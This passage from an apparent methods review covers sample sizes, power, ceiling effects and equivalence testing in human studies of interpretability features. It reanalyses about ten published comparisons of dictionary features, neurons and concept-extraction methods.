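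Hoyle and colleagues used simulations to plan their topic-model study. In the simulated intruder task, workers found the intruder 85% of the time in a coherent topic and one time in six otherwise. One model had four fewer coherent topics out of 50 than the other, which lowered its accuracy by about 5.5 points. Detecting this gap with 90% power in a one-sided test required 25 workers per topic. A similar simulation of three-point ratings required 15. The paper's main text gives 15 as the minimum for both tasks, but its published percentages for the intruder task fit about 26 answers per topic. Chang and colleagues' original study used eight workers, which is too few by either standard.

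In the study, each of three models supplied 50 topics per dataset, and each worker saw about 40 of the 150. D-VAE clearly had the best automatic scores. It also did better when people did the intruder task, but an older, non-neural model did better when they rated topics.

Hoyle and colleagues measured how often automatic scores are misleading by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 50 topics and treating them as the output of two models. Even with the best automatic scores, about one in five significant differences did not correspond to a meaningful difference in the human judgments. For most versions of the scores, the proportion was between 30% and 48%.

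The simulation treated the 50 topics as fixed, which is reasonable for a topic model with only 50. A study that samples 50 features from a dictionary of thousands cannot use the same numbers. If half of all features are coherent and the accuracies are the same, sampling the features alone gives the gap a standard error of 6.8 points. The power to detect a 5.5-point gap would then stay below about 20%, even with unlimited workers.

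### Tasks that are too easy

Even a large sample may show no gap between two methods if the task is so easy that both score close to 100%, which is called a ceiling effect. In Ghorbani and colleagues' study, for example, participants got nearly every question right in both conditions, which left almost no room for a difference.

Suppose the odds of a correct answer are 50% higher for features from method A than for features from method B. If B scores 80%, A will score 86%, and a study with one judgment per feature needs about 680 features per method to detect the difference. If B scores 97%, A will score 98%, and the study needs about 4,000 features per method.

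Zimmermann and colleagues made their main task as easy as possible by asking about the images that activated a unit most and least strongly. They then repeated it for two models with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even at the first increase in difficulty, and nearly to chance with synthetic examples. Units that were clear in the easy version were not reliably clear in the harder ones. Difficulty can therefore affect which method scores higher, and by how much. Researchers can use a pilot to choose a difficulty at which scores are well away from both chance and 100%, but they should choose it before they see which method it favours.

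### Significant results from small studies

When a small study finds a significant difference, the observed difference is probably larger than the true one. With 40 features per method and five judgments per feature, the gap between methods has a standard error of 5 points, so only an observed gap of at least 9.8 points is significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the study will find a significant gap 17% of the time, and those gaps will average about 12 points. With 314 features per method, significant gaps would average 5.6 points.

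If the true gap is only 2 points, about one in eight significant results from the small study will favour the wrong method. The problem is worse when researchers publish mainly significant results. Under such selection, smaller studies should report larger gaps, so Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2019 papers. They found only a slight tendency, which was not statistically significant.

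### Claims of no difference

Developers with a faster or cheaper method may want to show that its features are just as coherent as an older method's. This takes an equivalence test, as in the comparison of experts with laypeople, and the whole 90% confidence interval must fall within a margin chosen in advance.

If the two methods are truly equal, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin and 80% power needs 343 features per method and five judgments per feature. That is 9% more features than detecting a 5-point gap requires. If one method is actually 2 points better, which is still within the margin, the test needs 687 features per method.

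Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that there were no practically relevant differences between their models, but they tested for differences, not equivalence. Their 10-point threshold can serve as the margin for an equivalence test. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the 90% interval extends 4.2 points to either side of the observed gap, so two models would pass if their observed scores were less than 5.8 points apart. No pair could pass with a 4-point margin. The data can therefore support the conclusion for most pairs if only gaps of 10 points or more matter.

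The equivalence margin should depend on what difference would matter to users of the features. Hoyle and colleagues instead chose the smallest margin their design had enough power to test, which was 5 points in the intruder task. This made the test feasible, but the same method would give a less precise study a wider margin, and very different models could then count as equivalent.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A study of features could run a similar null test by repeatedly splitting one method's features at random into two groups and running the full analysis on them. If the groups differ significantly in much more than 5% of splits, the analysis is probably treating related judgments as independent.

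### When the variances are guesses

A common objection to power analysis is that it relies on variances nobody knows before the study. Wrong guesses can greatly change the number of features needed. With 30 judgments per feature, detecting a 5-point gap takes 171 features if the features' standard deviation is 0.15, but 413 if it is 0.25. Card and colleagues call estimating such quantities the hardest part of the analysis and recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values.

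Designs with few judgments per feature are less sensitive to this guess. With one right-or-wrong judgment per feature, the total variance depends only on average accuracy, so the study needs 1,005 features whether the standard deviation is 0.15 or 0.25. The variance is greatest at an accuracy of 50%, where the study would need 1,570. A team that collects one judgment on each of 1,570 features per method therefore has enough features for any spread of scores, leaving aside differences between raters.

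A pilot can replace a guessed standard deviation with a rough estimate. With 20 features, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the calculated number. Planning with a value from the upper part of this range is safer. A pilot this small is even less reliable for estimating the gap, and if researchers go ahead only when the pilot looks promising, the gap they plan for will usually be too large.

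Sequential designs let researchers adjust the sample during the study. They can check the overall spread of the scores halfway through, without looking at which method is ahead, and add features if the spread is larger than expected. They can also test for a difference after each batch and stop early if the result is clear. Repeated testing needs a stricter threshold, because five tests at the 5% level on accumulating data would produce a false positive about 14% of the time. Requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each of the five tests brings this back to 5%. Each new batch should contain new features as well as new judgments.

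Calculating power after a study from the difference it observed does not help because, as Card and colleagues point out, this only converts the p-value into another number. For example, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

A confidence interval is more informative because it uses the variation in the actual data. Miller recommends reporting the difference between two models with its standard error and interval, as well as each model's own score. Suppose a team planned for a standard deviation of 0.15, judged 314 features per method five times each, and observed a 4-point gap. If the planned standard deviation was correct, the interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. If the standard deviation is actually 0.25, the interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points. The study is then less precise than the team hoped, but the wider interval is still valid.

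## What published comparisons could and could not detect

Few papers on explainable AI report evidence from human raters. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) described a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, but even if this one missed four out of five, the share would be below 4%. Researchers who compare methods with human raters have therefore done more than most of the field, but their studies have often been too small to support some of their conclusions.

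### Ten comparisons

In the earliest of these studies, raters judged concepts cut from images. Ghorbani and colleagues compared 15 concepts from their clustering method, ACE, with 15 that people had labelled by hand. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses matrix factorisation to split a layer's activations into concepts, and can split a concept further into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. Raters saw five image crops of the same class and looked for the intruder, the one that came from a different concept.

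Other studies compare dictionary features with single neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) reports three online experiments on two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. It contrasts them with the work of Bricken and colleagues, in which one author rated 162 features and neurons of a language model. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 outsiders rated features and neurons from every layer of a vision transformer.

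Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared standard sparse autoencoders with gated ones, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. It compared them with gated autoencoders and with TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

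The remaining three studies compare images, models and texts. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tested MACO, which generates images that show what a unit responds to, against an older technique. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and colleagues) compared six vision transformers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) had people compare AI-written texts with texts that actually activate a feature.

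The table gives gaps in percentage points or, for ratings, as a percentage of the scale's range.

| Comparison | Features per method | Raters | Judgments per method | Blinding and controls | Reported gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues: ACE and hand-labelled concepts | 15 | 30 | 450 | hand-labelled concepts as control | 2 | 6 |
| *CRAFT*: sub-concepts and concepts | 15 | 36 experts; 37 laypeople | 540; 555 | same raters for both | 4.6; 5.9 | 16 |
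| Bricken and colleagues: features and neurons | about 81 | 1 author | about 81 | blind to method | medians of 12 and 0 | 0.44 standard deviations |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues: gated and standard autoencoders | 171 | 5 and 7, for two language models | 171 | blind to method, paired | 6.5 (90% interval 0 to 13) | 11 |
| *Jumping Ahead*: three types of autoencoder | 135 | 5 | 135 | blind to method | "similar" | 12 |
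| Fel and colleagues: two versions of MACO and an older technique | 57 | 174 in four groups | about 2,500 | one group saw no synthetic images | about 10 and 14 | 8 to 11 |
| Colin and colleagues: dictionary features and neurons | 80 | about 65 per condition | about 2,600 | separate groups; matched image categories in two experiments | 4.7; 8.9; 4.4 | 6 to 8 |
| Colin and colleagues: six vision transformers | 500 to 1,300 | 377 in total | up to 1,677 | scores anchored to chance | 6 to 15 | 3 to 5 |
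| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*: features and neurons, per layer | about 320 | researchers; 16 outsiders | about 320 | blind to method | features ahead in every layer | 9 |
| Tian and colleagues: real and AI-written texts | 24 and 62 texts | annotators | 24 and 62 | blind; unrelated texts as control | 4 | 26 |

The last column gives the smallest gap each comparison could detect with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Treating features as a sample from a larger population often makes this gap larger than the published analysis would suggest. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 times the value in that column to either side of the observed gap. For comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine vision models could detect a gap of about 7 points.

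Most of these estimates assume a standard deviation for the true feature scores. It is 15 points for the neuron experiments, 20 for *CRAFT* and 5 for ACE, where nearly everyone answered correctly. The correlation between matching features is set at 0.5 for *CRAFT* and at 0 to 0.5 for the neuron experiments, where raters' personal averages also vary by 5 points. For the gated autoencoders, the noise is taken from the published interval, and the estimate for *Jumping Ahead* assumes equally noisy ratings. The MACO figures assume 60% accuracy with the older technique. The estimate for the six transformers uses a standard deviation of 30 points for single scores. The per-layer figure and the figure for Bricken and colleagues both assume an even split between features and neurons, and the per-layer figure also assumes a standard deviation of 40% of the scale.

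### Advantages that the data support

Dictionary features scored higher than single neurons in all three studies that compared them. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater almost certainly found the features clearer. But the study had only one rater, who knew what the team hoped to find.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also recruited 16 people who were not experts in the field, because of concern about the same bias. Neither group knew which items were features and which were neurons. Both groups rated features significantly higher than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features respond to things like the space between two objects or a vanishing point. The researchers found that recognising such features took considerable effort, so the lower ratings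 may partly reflect how long raters were willing to look.

Colin and colleagues measured accuracy instead of ratings. Experiment I used the same two-alternative forced choice as Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine vision models. Participants can sometimes answer correctly in this task without understanding what the feature responds to. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the weakly activating ones show dogs, they only have to pick the fish. In Experiment II the researchers therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same categories as the strong ones. The advantage of dictionary features grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. In Experiment III they repeated the controlled version with VGG16 and found an advantage of 4.4 points. After looking through the trials themselves, they judged the control only partly successful.

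The published 95% intervals are about ±1.5 points for each condition, roughly the width expected if all 2,600 answers were independent. If the 80 units are treated as a sample, the interval for the gap in Experiment II runs from about 4 to 14 points, so the advantage of dictionary features holds for ResNet-50. In Experiments I and III, the interval excludes zero only if neurons and their matching dictionary features have fairly similar scores. All three experiments favour dictionary features, but the first two used the same units, so they aren't separate samples.

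The result also comes from an unusual kind of dictionary. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activations on those images into ten elements, and chose the element that was most often the strongest. This gives each neuron a natural element to compare it with, but the 80 elements are not a random sample from a dictionary for the whole layer. The researchers leave whole-layer dictionaries to future work.

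The MACO study shows why a comparison needs a control condition. Participants did the task from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study, choosing between two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square. Three groups also saw synthetic images of what the unit responds to, and a fourth group saw none. In a pilot with 42 people, participants without synthetic images were right 83% of the time. If the researchers had tested only people who saw MACO images, a score of 85% would have looked like a success. The answer was often obvious because one of the two squares covered only background, so for the main experiment the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

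Each of the 174 participants in Fel and colleagues' main experiment judged units for 19 classes in each of three networks. The researchers analyzed the answers using a mixed-effects regression with random effects for participants and classes. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with one version of MACO as with the older technique, and 1.9 times as high with the other version. If people were right 60% of the time with the older technique's images, these odds ratios would correspond to about 70% and 74% with the two versions of MACO.

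The regression allows some classes to be easier than others, but it assumes that MACO helps equally with all of them. If the benefit varied between classes with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the standard error would rise from 0.13 to about 0.17. The larger advantage would still be clear, while the smaller one would be borderline after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers also excluded 17 of their 191 recruits because they scored significantly below chance. If all 191 had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so most of the 17 must have misread the question or followed a misleading cue. If the synthetic images supplied that cue, the exclusions removed evidence against the technique that produced the images.

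Colin and colleagues' comparison of six vision transformers has the most features and the smallest minimum detectable difference. Participants clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature would be active. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. The median was 86 for ViT-B, a model trained on labelled images. Four foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks) of similar size scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Each scored below ViT-B by more than the study's minimum detectable difference. The study cannot rank CLIP against DINOv3, or SigLIP against DINOv2, because those differences are far too small.

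The team chose this broad design after a pilot with 80 features and ten questions per feature, which showed that adding features stabilised a model's average more than repeating questions did. For the main study, they took the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction on each of 559 images. The scores therefore apply to the features that a model relies on, which may be clearer or less clear than the rest of its dictionary.

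Participants in a second task described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 on a five-point scale, although its features were the hardest to locate and participants' descriptions of them agreed least. A study that measured only how well people felt they understood the features would have ranked DINOv2 first.

### Claims that remain open

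Colin and colleagues also suggest that the way foundation models are trained makes their features less interpretable. The sample size for this claim is the number of models, and only one of the supervised models is the same size as the foundation models. The four foundation models average 75.4, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If supervised models vary as much, a single one would differ from that average by 10.6 points or more about 15% of the time, even with no real difference between the two kinds. Settling the question would require several supervised models of the same size.

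The same limit applies to the search for what makes a model interpretable. The researchers correlated three measures of interpretability with nine model properties, calculating each of the 27 correlations across six models. Six correlations had p-values below 0.05, and all six involved either how tightly a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of an image or how well a model's broad categories match people's. If there were no real relationships, chance would produce one or two such results on average, but the measures overlap so much that false positives would also come in clusters. These relationships are promising hypotheses to test on other models.

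In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 is more interpretable than VGG16, and that comparing neurons hides the difference. Dictionary features scored 85.1% for ResNet-50 and 81.5% for VGG16 (p = 0.016), while neurons scored 76.2% and 77.1% (p = 0.71). Both p-values match one-sided tests of whether ResNet-50 scores higher. Treating the 80 units per model as a sample gives an interval of about −2 to +9 points for the 3.6-point gap between the two models' dictionary features.

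The comparison between the two models may depend on whether neurons or dictionary features are used, but this claim needs a separate test, because the same true gap can easily be significant in one condition and non-significant in the other. The two models' gains from using dictionary features differ by 8.9 − 4.4 = 4.5 points. Even under the more favourable assumption about correlated scores, the 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.5 to +10.5. The published test statistics, which compare participants and leave out the variation between units, imply a p-value of about 0.08.

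The reported effect of depth has the same weakness. Dictionary feature scores rose significantly with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction. However, if the two sets of scores are independent, the difference between the dictionary feature and neuron correlations is not significant for either model.

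*CRAFT*'s evidence for sub-concepts is weaker still. Laypeople found the intruder 67.0% of the time for sub-concepts and 61.1% for the original concepts (p = 0.043). Among machine learning experts, the figures were 74.8% and 70.2% (p = 0.18). The percentages are consistent with 15 questions per person in each condition, which would make the laypeople's advantage 33 more correct answers out of 555. Two unusually clear sub-concepts, each with 17 more correct answers than its parent concept, could account for the whole advantage. For new concepts, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to +17 percentage points. The results also give no reason to think sub-concepts help laypeople more than experts, since the gains differ by only 1.3 points.

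Experts' accuracy was 8 to 9 percentage points higher than laypeople's in both conditions, whereas Borowski and colleagues had found no significant difference between such groups. All participants were unpaid volunteers, so the experts may have done better because they were more interested in the task.

Raters in the *CRAFT* study also saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose which group it fitted better. They picked the sub-concept about 75% of the time (p < 0.001). This result is solid, but the method forms sub-concepts by dividing a concept into narrower groups, so a crop should usually resemble its own subgroup more than the parent concept, even if the subgroup is no easier to recognise.

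*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested every concept that each method extracted for seven tasks, which removes the uncertainty from sampling concepts for those particular sets. For each question, three workers looked for the intruder among four text examples. A single concept's score is still very noisy with three answers per question, and a claim about the methods in general would need more training runs or tasks.

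Other studies measure whether concepts are useful, which is easy to confuse with whether they are coherent. In one part of the *CRAFT* study, people learned to predict a classifier's output with or without explanations. Relative to a score of 1 for people without explanations, people scored 1.38 with CRAFT's concepts and 1.15 with ACE's when the task was to tell huskies from wolves. When it was to tell two kinds of fox apart, they scored 0.88 and 0.78, worse than with no explanations. Coherent concepts can evidently fail to help, for instance if they leave out what distinguishes the two classes.

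*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a similar comparison of three concept methods, with 114 to 190 participants per task. The researchers showed all concepts as boxes on the image so that presentation would not affect the result. The group for each method had 18 to 45 people. If individual participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the comparison of *VisionLogic*'s own method with CRAFT could detect differences of about 10 to 13 points, depending on the task.

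### Claims of no difference

Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features are "at least comparable" to standard ones, and their interval supports this, although they did not run an equivalence test. The claim requires only that gated features are not worse, and the lower end of the 90% interval for their advantage is zero. The data therefore rule out all but a negligible disadvantage at the 5% level. The data don't show that the two types are equally good, because gated features could be ahead by as much as 13% of the scale.

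The study's features came from 27 pairs of autoencoders, each pair trained on a different part of one of two language models, so a single lucky training run could not decide the result. Larger studies often ignore this problem. The standard autoencoders had 50% more features to equalize training compute, because gated autoencoders take more compute to train. The result might differ if both types had the same number of features.

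*Jumping Ahead* used a similar design with 81 autoencoders. Five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder, in random order, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it had mostly one meaning. The paper describes the three types of autoencoder as similarly interpretable because their ratings had similar distributions. If the true gap were 6.5% of the scale, the same as the lead of gated features over standard ones, the study would have found a significant difference only about 31% of the time. An equivalence test would have needed a margin of about 13% of the scale to have an 80% chance of passing. The results suggest that none of the three types is likely to be drastically worse than the others, but they don't show that the choice of type has no effect on coherence.

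Automated scores in the same paper did differ slightly between the types. An AI model described 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders and then predicted their activity from the descriptions. With so many features, even small differences can be distinguished from chance, but 405 human ratings are too few to show whether people would notice them. Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison had the same problem, since the winning method's lead shrank when the scores relied on human ratings alone.

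Fel and colleagues wrote that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the older technique does not. The older technique's advantage over no images was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the published coefficients put it at 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points, with an uncorrected 95% interval from roughly 0 to 12. The older images may well have helped, but less than MACO did.

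In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues make the broadest claim of this kind, describing interpretability as unrelated to how well a model performs. With six models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.92 or larger. The correlation between image classification accuracy and the ability to locate features was −0.48, with a 95% interval from about −0.93 to +0.54. These data are compatible with anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate positive relationship.

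A replication can also depend on an untested claim of no difference. In Experiment I of the neuron study, participants scored 78.8% on neurons of ResNet-50, while Zimmermann and colleagues had found 83.0% on nearly the same units. Colin and colleagues considered these results similar enough to count as a replication, but the 4.2-point difference is almost as large as the 4.7-point advantage of dictionary features in Experiment I. The two studies recruited participants on different platforms, which could explain the lower score without affecting the comparison within Experiment I.

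### Small studies as sanity checks

Researchers often defend small human studies as a check on automated measures. Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the automated metrics in their paper as imperfect proxies and collected human ratings to get a more qualitative picture. Paulo and Belrose likewise used their own answers to validate a model judge. Chiaburu and colleagues limited a user study to two features because even two took participants 25 minutes on average.

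This defence is reasonable when the check is meant to catch large failures. If 20% of a dictionary's features are meaningless, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 5% are meaningless, the chance is 64%. A study with 20 features per method and five judgments per feature can detect a gap of about 20 points. That is enough to identify a method with mostly incoherent features despite good automated scores, but not to rank two methods that both work reasonably well.

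A sanity check is informative only if a bad method would fail it. Ghorbani and colleagues' intruder task had a ceiling effect, with participants making only about 3 mistakes in 450 answers on ACE's concepts and 12 on the hand-labelled ones. Nine people missing the same hand-labelled concept would explain the difference. In the more demanding second experiment, thirty people compared four segments from one concept with four random segments from images of the same class, and judged the concept more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. Meaningless clusters would probably have done much worse on both measures.

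Chiaburu and colleagues' user study was less able to reveal that people did not understand the features. It started with 21 participants and used two of the most strongly activating features of an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, one that responded to bare branches and one that responded to bodies of water. Participants described each feature and predicted how active it would be on new images. The researchers then removed the responses of anyone whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". People who did not understand the features would give such answers, so the remaining data overstate how well participants understood them. The study can still show whether people who recognise a feature make predictions similar to an AI model's, which is closer to its purpose.

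Tian and colleagues built a more convincing check. They measured a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. An AI model wrote ten new texts in the style of a feature's activating examples, and the sensitivity score was the share that activated the feature. A low score could mean that the feature misses relevant text or that the AI model wrote unsuitable text. To distinguish these explanations, annotators took 62 AI-written texts that had not activated the intended feature and compared them with the feature's real examples.

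The annotators rated 79% of the AI-written texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples. They also rated 24 other real examples and 16 texts written for unrelated features, without knowing which kind each text was. They called 83% of the real examples "indistinguishable" and none of the unrelated texts even "closely related". The true rate for real examples could be as much as 22 points higher than for AI-written texts, so the study doesn't show that the two were equally good. They don't need to be for the main purpose, because most of the failures come from the features if the true share of AI-written texts that are indistinguishable is anywhere between 67% and 87%, as the sample suggests. This applies to features with clear automated descriptions, the only kind the annotators saw.

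The check does not cover the paper's finding that wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. An AI model might be worse at writing texts that suit the narrower features of a wide dictionary, and that alone could produce the trend. To rule this out, people would have to judge texts from narrow and wide dictionaries separately. With 31 texts from each, they could detect only a difference of about 29 percentage points or more in the share of suitable texts. The researchers also excluded rare features and those that stopped activating when the surrounding text was shortened. These filters removed 51% of features from dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 79% from dictionaries of about a million, so the averages cover a much smaller share of the wider dictionaries.
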